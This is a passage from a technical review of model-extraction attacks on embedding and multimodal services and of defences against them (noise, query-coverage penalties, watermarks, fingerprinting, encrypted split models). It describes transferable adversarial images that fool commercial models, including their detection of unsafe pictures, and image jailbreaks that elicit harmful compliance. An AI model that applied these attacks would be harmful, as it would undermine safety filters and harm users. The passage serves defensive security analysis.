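The researchers recovered W only for ada and babbage. To protect the weights of the other three models, they estimated the cost of the attack without carrying it out. At OpenAI's request, they did not publish the lengths for the two GPT-3.5 models. They also deleted the data they had taken.

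OpenAI and Google then changed their services to block the attack or make it more expensive. Carlini and colleagues suggest refusing requests that both raise token scores and ask for log-probabilities, because the attack costs about ten times as much when each request can do only one of these. They also suggest adding noise to the scores, though this would make them somewhat less useful.

"Stealing Part of a Production Language Model" describes a method for extracting a language model's final layer from its output scores. The paper reports no obvious way to extend the method past that layer, and no immediate practical use for the layer itself. The method gives no access to a vision encoder, because all the language model's nonlinear layers lie between the encoder and the scores. The result is more relevant to services that return the output of a linear layer directly, as some embedding services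 do.

### Embedding services built on Gemini

Google's Gemini Embedding 2 is an exception to the rule that frontier models return only text. Shanbhogue and colleagues started from Gemini's own weights and trained the network further for search and similar tasks. A customer can send text, images, video or audio, and Gemini's conversion steps turn the input into tokens. The network produces a vector mᵢ for each of the L tokens, and the service returns

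$$e = F\left(\frac{1}{L}\sum_{i=1}^{L} m_i\right)$$

where F is a matrix that converts the average to 3,072 numbers.

Ordinary extraction works on this service in principle. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (Zhang, Jha and colleagues, 2023) quotes a price of $0.0025 per image for an earlier Google embedding service. At that price, vectors for 200,000 images would cost $500, and Dziedzic and colleagues used that many queries to copy an image encoder in 2022. However, the copy would imitate a search encoder descended from Gemini and could not write answers as Gemini does. Each vector combines all the tokens after they have passed through every layer, so it contains no separate output from the vision steps. Google also changed the network so that each token's vector depends on the tokens after it as well as those before it, which makes the network less like Gemini.

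The returned vectors might reveal one fact about the underlying network, the length of the mᵢ. F is linear, like the last layer of a language model, so the counting argument of Carlini and colleagues should apply. If the mᵢ have fewer than 3,072 entries, all the returned vectors lie in a smaller subspace, and a few thousand queries would be enough to find its dimension. Otherwise, an outsider learns only that the mᵢ have at least 3,072 entries. Shanbhogue and colleagues don't give the length of the mᵢ, and nobody appears to have published this measurement.

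Customers have more to lose from leaked vectors than Google does. *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* recovered, word for word, nearly half of its short health requests from an OpenAI encoder's vectors. That test used text, and the results may differ for images.

In *The Vision Encoder as a Privacy Boundary*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested whether pictures can be recovered from the visual tokens inside open multimodal models. Chat users never see these tokens, but a provider may cache them, log them or send them between servers. The team trained a decoder to turn the tokens back into pictures, using 96 document pages that each showed a five-character access code, then tried to read the codes on 24 new pages. They recovered 21 of the 24 codes from Gemma 4's encoder-free model and 22 from Fuyu, which is also encoder-free, but none from Qwen3-VL or InternVL, which have vision encoders.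 In a larger test with 48 pages, they recovered 42 and 46 codes from the encoder-free models and again none from the others.

The amount of data doesn't explain the difference, since InternVL's tokens held slightly more numbers per picture than Gemma's. With InternVL, the decoder could locate the code on the page but couldn't make out the characters. Zhou and colleagues conclude that a vision encoder keeps the general content of a picture and discards the fine strokes needed to read text. Adding noise to Gemma's tokens didn't stop the decoder, but averaging neighbouring tokens did.

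Gemini Embedding 2 averages all its tokens, which probably makes exact text in a picture harder to recover than it was from Gemma. But the tokens exchange information across many layers before the averaging, so the result may preserve more than an average of raw patches would. The service can also find the right document page from a question about it, which means its vectors hold at least some of the page's content.

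### Misleading pictures built on public encoders

An adversarial image is a picture with small changes that make a model misread it. In a transfer attack, the attacker works out the changes on models they have and then uses the picture against one they don't. Against multimodal models, the attacker usually chooses a target picture t and looks for a change δ to the original picture x that makes the two look alike to several public encoders f₁, …, f_K:

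$$\max_{\delta}\ \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\cos\big(f_k(x+\delta),\, f_k(t)\big) \quad \text{subject to } |\delta_i| \le \varepsilon \text{ for every colour value } i$$

Most tests allow each colour value, which runs from 0 to 255, to change by at most 16. The attacker never queries the commercial model while making the picture.

An early attack on Google's Bard chatbot succeeded 22% of the time, according to *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models* (2025). M-Attack, introduced by Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025) in *A Frustratingly Simple Yet Highly Effective Attack Baseline*, used three public CLIP-type encoders. It succeeded on 95% of pictures against GPT-4o and 78% against Gemini 2.0, but only 29% against Claude 3.5. Against the more recent GPT-4.5 and Claude 3.7, it succeeded on 95% and 37%. Reasoning versions of these models were about as easy to fool as the ordinary ones,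 and Li and colleagues suggest this may be because the two versions share vision components.

These percentages depend on what counts as success. Li and colleagues had each commercial model describe the altered picture and the target picture, then had a language model score the similarity of the two descriptions from 0 to 1. They counted any score above 0.3 as a success. Under a stricter test, where the description of the altered picture had to include every keyword that people had assigned to the target picture, M-Attack succeeded 13% of the time against GPT-4o.

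Nie, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *One Attack to Fool Them All*, tested M-Attack and their own method, O-Attack, against 24 models on 1,000 pictures. Both methods used the same three public encoders, and an attack had to score above 0.5 to count as a success. The table gives success rates in percent. The last column shows results with the permitted pixel change halved to 8.

| Model | M-Attack | O-Attack | O-Attack, half the change |
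|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 29.1 | 77.2 | 52 |
| Claude 4.6 | 42.8 | 81.6 | 40 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 38.2 | 80.9 | 53 |
| Grok 4.3 | 37.6 | 85.7 | 57 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 49.5 | 79.7 | 25 |
| MiniMax M3 | 23.9 | 64.6 | – |
| MiMo V2.5 | 31.1 | 62.3 | – |
| Seed 2.0 | 12.6 | 49.2 | – |

Against ten frontier models, the average rose from 36.2% to 77.1%. The attackers knew no more about their targets than M-Attack's developers did, and gained those 41 points only by using the same public encoders differently. Another method, which added two more open models as stand-ins, averaged 64.6%. For now, the quality of the method seems to matter at least as much as how closely the stand-ins resemble the target.

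Models still vary widely in how easily they are fooled. The same attack fooled Grok 86% of the time and Seed 49%. Versions from one company can differ just as much. *On Success and Simplicity* (2026) tested whether small GPT models would match an altered picture to an altered caption, using an older open model as the stand-in. One existing attack succeeded about 69% of the time on GPT-4.1 nano and mini, but only 33% on GPT-5 nano and 47% on GPT-5 mini. Outsiders can't tell whether the newer models have a different encoder or had training that made them more robust.

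The mistakes carry over to practical tasks. Nie and colleagues asked GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 to identify unsafe pictures in four categories. GPT-5.5 caught 76.3% of the unaltered pictures and Claude caught 65.7%. After O-Attack, they caught 9.1% and 1.0%. On ordinary questions about pictures, the attack cut the average accuracy of six commercial models from 60.7% to 16.1%. Asking GPT-5.5 to reason for longer didn't help, and at the high setting the attack's success rate rose from 64% to 70%.

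### When the pictures don't transfer

Zhang and colleagues found that transfer can fail completely between encoders with different designs. They made images that public encoders would place next to a chosen text label. Images built on a CLIP vision transformer reached the label every time on ImageBind, whose image encoder started from the same type of CLIP encoder. They reached it only 1% of the time on AudioCLIP, which started from a CLIP encoder with an older design, ResNet-50. Images built on the ResNet version reached the label 88% of the time on AudioCLIP and never on ImageBind. Images built on both types at once reached it 100% of the time on ImageBind and 90% on AudioCLIP.

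Only 3% of the pictures made with the same method transferred directly to Amazon's Titan, a paid embedding service whose design is secret. Zhang and colleagues then used the pictures as a starting point and improved them by querying Titan, which raised success to 42%, compared with 30% for queries alone. They tested about 50 pictures, so these figures are rough. They suspect that Titan is partly based on CLIP, but allow that the attack may also work on unrelated encoders.

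Image jailbreaks, which are pictures that get a model to comply with harmful requests, are much harder to transfer between models than pictures that change how a model describes an image. Schaeffer and colleagues optimised image jailbreaks on more than 40 open multimodal models. The pictures always worked on the model they were built for but almost never on another. Transfer was no better when the models shared a vision encoder or when the pictures were optimised on eight models at once.

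Jailbreaks transferred only between nearly identical models. Four models with the same starting weights were trained on overlapping data, and a jailbreak built on the first raised the harmfulness score of the others from about 15% to between 40% and 60%, compared with 87.5% on the first. It failed completely on a model that had the same starting weights but whose projector had a separate training stage. Even a little more training on the same data weakened the effect. Attacking eight very similar models together produced images that worked well on a ninth, but few outsiders will have eight models that similar to GPT or Claude.

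The two kinds of attack probably transfer differently because they target different parts of the model. To make a model describe a dog as a market, an attacker only has to change the vision encoder's output, and public encoders trained on similar pictures represent a market in similar ways. A jailbreak has to steer what the language model does next, which depends on the projector and the language model's weights. Schaeffer and colleagues say they don't fully understand the difference, and they don't claim that transferable jailbreaks are impossible.

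### What a faithful copy would add

Attackers can already use public encoders to change how several frontier models describe most pictures. O-Attack succeeded on 77% to 82% of pictures against GPT 5.4, Claude 4.6 and Gemini 3.1, so a perfect copy of those models' vision components could raise the success rate by at most 18 to 23 percentage points. A copy could add more against a resistant model such as Seed 2.0.

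A copy would be most useful for changes that people can't see. When the permitted pixel change was halved, O-Attack's success on the same three models dropped to between 40% and 53%, so a copy could add at most 47 to 60 points. With ImageBind's real weights, Zhang and colleagues got the chosen label for 93% of pictures by changing each colour value by at most 1. Forcing a label is easier than fooling a chatbot, so the gain against GPT or Claude might be smaller.

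Copying only the vision encoder would probably do little to help an attacker jailbreak a model with images. In experiments by Schaeffer and colleagues, the model used to develop the images and the target model often had the same vision encoder, yet the images still failed to jailbreak the target. An attacker would need something close to the whole model, which in practice means stealing its weights.

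Attackers can't obtain a faithful copy through a chat service, but they might get a useful one from an embedding service built on the same model. Nobody appears to have tested whether pictures built on a copy of Gemini Embedding 2 would fool Gemini. The two models started from the same weights, which favours transfer, but AudioCLIP gives reason for doubt. Pictures built on CLIP fooled a partly trained version of AudioCLIP but not the finished version. A copy also tends to agree with its original less on adversarial pictures than on ordinary ones, as Jagielski and colleagues found with classifiers.

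When the target is the embedding service itself, a copy could save a lot of money. The attack on Titan cost about $108 per 100 pictures, or roughly 18,000 queries per picture at $0.00006 each. The same number of queries would cost about $45 per picture at Google's price of $0.0025 per query. The 2022 copy of Clarifai's image encoder took only 5,000 queries in total. An attacker who wants to make many pictures would therefore do better to train a copy first, provided that pictures made with the copy also fool the original.

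If a lab builds on a public encoder and leaves it frozen, attackers already have that part of the model. *The Security Threat of Compressed Projectors in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) points out that attackers can get the encoder's weights from public CLIP checkpoints, while the projector and language model are harder to obtain. *VEAttack* (2025) and *PA-Attack* (2026) study attackers who have only the model's vision encoder. According to *VEAttack*, these attackers don't need to know which question the user will ask, whereas attacks that use the full model need a new image for each task.

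Further training of the encoder gives the lab some protection. The AudioCLIP result suggests that enough of it can stop a picture built on the public version from working. But the lab can't count on this, since O-Attack succeeds against commercial models that presumably differ a lot from any public encoder. *Grounding-Driven Attack* (2026) reports that direct transfer is weaker against closed commercial models but that combining several stand-ins strengthens it.

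A lab may also give attackers a better stand-in for its model by publishing smaller, related ones. Google lets anyone download Gemma 4's vision encoder. Whether Gemini uses a similar encoder is not public, but if it does, attackers could craft attack images with Gemma's encoder without copying Gemini's. It is uncertain whether public stand-ins help against encoder-free models. Nie and colleagues fooled Gemma 3 71% of the time, but the 24 models in their study did not include the encoder-free Gemma 4 12B or Inkling.

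## Which protections are worth their cost

A provider can make an encoder harder to copy by distorting the vectors it returns, but this also distorts them for honest customers. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li et al., 2025) describes this trade-off as especially hard to manage where customers need high accuracy. Free encoders make the trade-off easier to judge because they limit how much a copy can be worth.

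### When a defence pays for itself

Suppose customers pick whichever encoder searches best. Let P be the score of the paid encoder, F the score of the best free one, and C the score of a copy made with no defence in place. A defence lowers the paid encoder's own score by d points and lowers the copy's score to C′. The provider's lead over its best rival is P − max(C, F) without the defence and P − d − max(C′, F) with it. The defence therefore increases the lead only if

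$$d < \max(C,F) - \max(C',F)$$

A defence is worth using only if honest customers lose less from it than the copy loses in added value over the free encoder. The copy's loss can never exceed that added value, C − F, and it is zero when the copy is worse than the free encoder.

OpenAI's text-embedding-3-large easily fails this test. In 2024 it scored 55.4 on the retrieval part of MTEB, and Snowflake's free encoder scored 55.1, so even a perfect copy would have been only 0.3 points better than the free model. Morris and colleagues found that adding a small amount of random noise lowered another encoder's retrieval quality by about 2%. The same loss would have lowered OpenAI's score to 54.3, below the free encoder's. Adding noise to prevent copying would therefore have given OpenAI's customers a reason to leave, even though a copy offered little advantage over the free encoder.

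A bigger lead over free encoders doesn't always justify a defence either. The legal-search firm from the earlier example scored 82, and a tuned free encoder scored 78. A copy that lost 4% of the firm's score would reach 78.7, only 0.7 points above the free encoder. The table is for a hypothetical defence that lowers the firm's score by 2 points and makes the copy useless.

| | No defence | Defence costing 2 points |
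|---|---|---|
| The firm's encoder | 82.0 | 80.0 |
| The copy | 78.7 | Useless |
| The free encoder after tuning | 78.0 | 78.0 |
| The firm's lead over its best rival | 3.3 | 2.0 |

The firm is better off tolerating the copy. The defence would be worthwhile only if the copy scored above 80, and so lost less than about 2.4% of the original's quality.

The calculation covers only search quality, not price or convenience. Attackers who want a copy to decode stolen vectors or plant documents don't care about its search quality, but they can mostly manage without a copy. Researchers usually test these defences on classification rather than search. Ranking thousands of documents depends on smaller differences between vectors, so a defence that barely affects a classifier may do more harm to search.

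### Noise, and copiers who remove it

Random noise probably hurts customers more than copiers. Suppose the provider adds noise ε, which averages zero, to the true vector t, and the copier trains a network to output s. The expected squared error is

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|s-(t+\varepsilon)\|^2 = \|s-t\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\,\|\varepsilon\|^2$$

The copy doesn't affect the last term, so the error is still smallest when s equals the true vector. With enough texts, the noise largely averages out during training, but it doesn't average out for an honest customer who stores one noisy vector per document.

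Dubiński, Pawlak and colleagues (2023) tested noise as a defence for image encoders in *Bucks for Buckets (B4B)*. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 lowered accuracy by less than 1% for both customers and people copying the model. A standard deviation of 10 lowered it by 15% to more than 40% for both groups. Noise strong enough to hinder copying therefore also made the encoder much less useful to customers.

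Other distortions don't average out so easily. A provider can round each number, or keep only the largest entries of a vector and set the rest to zero. BESA, an attack by Ren and colleagues, tries to restore the original vectors before training the copy. The copier trains some encoders and applies common distortions to their output vectors to get pairs of clean and distorted vectors. One set of networks learns from these pairs to recognise which distortion a service uses, and another learns to undo it.

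Ren and colleagues added this restoration step to three earlier copying methods and tested it on small image encoders. The largest gain was on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. When the service combined rounding with noise, the step raised the copy's accuracy from 71.2% to 95.9%. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, when the service used one distortion at a time, copies scored 62% to 66% without the step and 71% to 79% with it. On a set of larger photographs, the gain was mostly 4 to 8 percentage points.

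The attack also helped against distortions the copier had not prepared for, though usually less. When the copier had prepared for rounding and noise but the service kept only the largest entries, the attack raised the basic method's accuracy on MNIST from 57.4% to 64.5%. Training the restoring network was the slowest part and took four to nine hours for each set of pictures, but the copier can reuse the network against other services.

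Nobody has shown that this works on the long vectors of a commercial text encoder. But every point a copier recovers raises C′ and makes the defence less valuable, while customers still lose the full d.

### Penalising customers who ask about everything

B4B, the defence that Dubiński and colleagues proposed, adds noise only for suspicious customers, whom it identifies by how much of the embedding space their queries cover. A customer who sorts photographs of clothing gets vectors from a small part of that space, while a copier wants vectors from all of it.

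The service divides the space into 4,096 regions and records the share x of them that each customer's vectors have reached. With the settings in their main test, the standard deviation of the noise is

$$\sigma = 10^{-6}\,(10^{7.5x}-1)$$

A customer who has reached 30% of the regions gets negligible noise, about 0.0002. The noise rises to 0.03 at 60% and to 1 at 80%. In tests, noise of about 0.5 reduced accuracy to the level of guessing. Ordinary tasks reached less than 30% of the regions after 50,000 queries, while a broad collection of photographs reached about 80% after 100,000.

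The defense barely changed honest customers' accuracy on CIFAR-10, which went from 90.41% to 90.24%. It cut the accuracy of a copy made with 50,000 queries from 65.2% to 35.7%, and of one made with 100,000 queries from 68.1% to 12.0%. Sending more queries made the copy worse because the defense responded by adding more noise.

A copier could spread the queries over several accounts, so B4B applies a different secret transformation, such as a shuffle or a change of axes, to each account's vectors. To combine vectors from two accounts, the copier has to send some of the same pictures through both and work out how to convert one set into the other. The copy reached 39.6% with two accounts of 50,000 queries each, and 26.6% with 100,000 queries spread over six accounts.

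These are the best results for any defence that tries to stop copying while it happens, but they may not carry over to text. Tamber and colleagues sent web passages and searches, as a web search company would, so an honest customer with a broad collection would be mistaken for a thief and get noisy vectors. Someone copying a legal encoder would send legal texts, as law firms do, and might never get them.

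The secret transformations would also inconvenience customers. Two departments with separate accounts could no longer search each other's indexes, and vectors from a free companion model such as voyage-4-nano would no longer match those from the paid service.

A plain query limit has a similar problem, because a usable copy of Cohere's encoder took 100,000 texts and many ordinary customers have more documents than that. Ren and colleagues still recommend query limits and detection of unusual behaviour, since their attack repairs the answers but doesn't disguise the queries. They add that if a detector responds by distorting the answers, as B4B does, an attacker can still try to repair them with their method.

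### Proving that someone made a copy

A watermark leaves a hidden pattern in the vectors, which a copy then learns along with everything else. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Geometry-Aware Localized Watermarking for Copyright Protection in Embedding-as-a-Service*, describe one called GeoMark. The provider secretly picks the vector of one real text as the target, w, and five other vectors, the anchors, that lie far from w and from each other. When a customer's text has a vector e among the 4% nearest to any anchor, the service moves it slightly towards the target and rescales it to length one:

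$$e' = \frac{e + 0.4\,w}{\|e + 0.4\,w\|}$$

For example, if a text's vector is e = (1, 0) and the target's is w = (0, 1), the text's vector becomes e′ = (0.93, 0.37). It still points mostly in its original direction, but its cosine with the target has risen from 0 to 0.37. To test a suspect service, the provider sends it the target text, some texts near the anchors and some that aren't. If the service is a copy, its vectors for the texts near the anchors should be unusually close to its vector for the target.

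In tests on OpenAI's text-embedding-ada-002, the GeoMark watermark lowered classification accuracy by at most 0.31 points on four collections of text. It identified the copied models in every test, including after the copier had paraphrased the training texts, removed or rearranged some of the numbers in each vector, or tried to find and delete the watermark. Each of three older watermarks failed at least one of these tests. GeoMark did not flag copies trained on unmarked vectors.

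The average cosine between vectors before and after marking was about 0.98. Since the scheme is meant to leave about four fifths of vectors unchanged, the average for the marked fifth must have been roughly 0.9. Chen and colleagues did not measure the effect on search, where a shift of that size could change which documents reach the top ten.

Fingerprinting avoids this cost because the provider doesn't alter its vectors at all. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Rotation, Scale, and Translation Resilient Black-box Fingerprinting for Intellectual Property Protection*, send the same texts to the original and the suspect. They then look for the rotation R, the scaling factor α and the shift b that bring the suspect's vectors pᵢ as close as possible to the original's vectors qᵢ:

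$$\min_{R,\,\alpha,\,b}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\|\alpha R p_i + b - q_i\|^2$$

If the suspect is a copy, very little distance should remain after alignment. This works even if a thief rotates every vector to disguise where it came from, as with the rotated encoder in the toy search. On one set of emails, a disguise raised the distance between copy and original from 0.04 to 25.4, and alignment brought it back to 0.03.

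The provider then compares the remaining distance with the distances between the suspect and three other models. With 5,000 inputs, the difference was statistically significant in every test (p ≤ 0.001). With 1,000 texts or fewer, the method was unreliable for text encoders.

The published tests used copies as suspects, so they don't show how often the method would accuse an innocent encoder. False accusations are a concern because separately trained encoders tend to arrange texts in similar patterns, which allowed Jha and colleagues to translate between them. For text, the three comparison models were also modified versions of the original. A convincing accusation would need comparisons with many unrelated encoders.

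Watermarks and fingerprints also require the provider to get vectors from the suspect, so they work mainly against someone who resells embeddings. Free encoders have taken away most of the profit in reselling. A company that uses a copy privately, to search an old index or to rank documents in its own product, never shows its vectors to anyone, so these methods can't detect it.

### Withholding vectors and hiding the backbone

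A company whose product is search can return documents instead of embeddings, as Harvey and Cursor do. Its customers lose nothing, and someone trying to copy the model has far less to learn from.

*A Systematic Study of Model Extraction Attacks on Graph Foundation Models* also suggests returning similarity scores instead of vectors, or shortening the vectors. Returning scores protects less than it seems to, because the cosines between a set of vectors determine their whole arrangement except for its orientation. A copier who collects enough scores can therefore rebuild vectors that work as well for search as the originals. For an encoder with 1,024 dimensions, scores against 1,024 well-chosen reference texts are enough to place any new text. If each request returns one score, the copier needs about a thousand times as many requests as when each returns a vector, which makes query limits much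 more useful. The rebuilt vectors wouldn't work with an index built using the original encoder unless the copier also had some of that index's vectors.

Shortening the vectors does less, because shorter vectors can search almost as well as long ones.

Hiding the backbone, as Tamber and colleagues advise, does not reduce search quality for customers, so it passes the test above whatever its benefit. The benefit may be small, since the copies they made of OpenAI's and Cohere's encoders lost about the same share of quality on unfamiliar material, although only Cohere's backbone was easy to guess. A provider can also avoid publishing vectors that could be used to train a copy. Cohere had published its vectors for MS MARCO and the BEIR collections.

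### Publishing the encoder and protecting the last layers

A company that tunes a free encoder doesn't need to hide the part that everyone can download. *Gecko* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a classification service built on this idea. Its example is a service that checks chest X-rays for pneumonia, where both the patient's image and the model are private.

The customer runs a public image encoder on their own computer, encrypts the result and sends it to the company. The company runs its small private predictor on the encrypted numbers using fully homomorphic encryption, which allows arithmetic on data without decrypting it. The customer decrypts the answer without seeing the predictor, and the company never sees the picture.

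This is much faster than encrypting the whole calculation. On CIFAR-10, Gecko took 0.99 seconds with the public network ResNet50v2, while earlier systems that protected an entire network of similar size took 145 and 188 seconds. Accuracy was about the same.

Wei and colleagues worried that publishing the encoder would make the private predictor easier to copy. An encoder's final layer has already discarded most of the information in a picture, so if the predictor received only that layer's output, a copier who could see it would have a simpler relationship to learn. Gecko therefore sends the predictor information from every stage of the public network. It compresses the outputs of 52 layers to 2,000 numbers each with a fixed random calculation, for a total of 104,000.

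They tested the risk with 6,400 queries on Caltech101, a set of photographs in 101 categories:

| What the copier did | Accuracy of the copy |
|---|---|
| Copied an ordinary classifier built on the same public network | 93.11% |
| Copied Gecko, retraining the whole network | 85.71% |
| Copied Gecko, reusing its public network unchanged | 83.38% |
| Copied Gecko, reusing everything it makes public | 55.81% |

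Gecko scored 95.48% and the ordinary classifier 94.54%. Reusing the public parts gave the copier no advantage, so publishing them did not add to the risk. When the researchers gave the predictor only final-layer features, copies scored 19 to 27 points higher with 200 to 5,000 queries. Publishing some of the private weights was worse still, adding 43 to 44 points at 5,000 queries.

Gecko does not prevent copying, and a copy with 85.71% accuracy is still useful. Its simplest version also has a weakness that the tests were too small to reveal. The private predictor is a single linear layer, so each answer gives the customer linear equations in the layer's weights. After about 104,001 sufficiently varied queries, a customer could in principle solve for the whole layer, apart from rounding errors. Limiting queries per customer or using a predictor with more than one layer would help against this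 attack.

The same arithmetic shows a risk for anyone who sells embeddings. Suppose a company adds one private linear layer to a public encoder with 1,024-number vectors and returns the output vectors. An outsider who guesses the encoder can calculate the private layer exactly from 1,025 texts, for less than a cent. Splitting a model into public and private parts is safer when the service returns labels or documents and the private part is not linear. Wei and colleagues measured copying only on image classifiers, so the split's value for text search is unknown.

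### What a contract can do

A provider's terms can forbid customers to train a model on its vectors. Such a clause doesn't reduce search quality, but it must be worded carefully to avoid harming honest customers. Many of them buy vectors to train something on them, such as a classifier that sorts emails, so a ban on all training would ban ordinary use of the product. A narrower clause could allow classifiers and private encoders but forbid customers to sell or publish a copy of the provider's model. Index owners could then encode queries on their own machines, which would do the provider little harm beyond the lost fees.

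Contracts mainly restrain companies with something to lose. A copier who opens an account under a false name risks little more than the account. Even respectable users can overlook terms, as the designers of search systems built on NV-Embed-v2 may have done. Zhao and colleagues describe the legal side of model extraction, particularly intellectual property, as underexplored. To enforce its terms, a provider would also need evidence, and a fingerprint can supply some without degrading the embeddings other users receive.

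### Matching the measure to the asset

Companies here mostly have to protect assets other than the quality of a general encoder. The table lists what could go wrong with each asset when attackers can already download good encoders.

| Asset | Threat that remains | Measure that fits |
|---|---|---|
| General text encoder | A cheap copy, which for most services is no better than a free model | Undistorted vectors, a secret backbone, clear terms, fingerprinting |
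| Encoder tuned on private data | A copy made from returned vectors, or stolen weights | Returning documents instead of vectors, guarding the weights |
| Stored vectors | Thieves who recover the text from the vectors | Encryption, restricted access, keeping the text elsewhere |
| Searchable collection | Planted documents, most of which need no copy | Control over who can add documents, hybrid search for optimised strings |
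| Vision encoder in a frontier model | Misleading pictures built on public encoders, or theft of the whole model | Guarding the weights, testing against such pictures |

The company should assume that anyone who obtains its stored vectors can recover much of the original text. Disk encryption protects the vectors if the disk is stolen, but not if an intruder takes over the running database, which normally has to decrypt the vectors to compare them.

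A company can also rotate every vector with a secret matrix before uploading it to another firm's database, and rotate each query the same way. Search quality stays the same, and that firm can no longer check a guess at a text by embedding it and comparing the vectors. The protection weakens quickly if some of the texts leak along with their vectors. Chen, Xu and Bjerva found that a secret shuffle of the entries hardly slowed their attack once they had matching pairs. The company should therefore store the matrix and the original texts outside that database.

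Guarding the weights matters more for an encoder tuned on private data than for a general one, because nobody can download a substitute trained on the same data. Stolen weights also reproduce every vector exactly, unlike a copy trained on the vectors returned for queries. Providers can restrict which employees read the weights and log each access without reducing customers' search quality.

The vision encoder in a frontier model is usually part of a much larger set of weights, so whatever protects the model also protects the encoder. Keeping the encoder secret would add little protection, since adversarial images made with public encoders already fool most commercial models. Spending money to make the model resist those images would protect users whether or not anyone copied the encoder.
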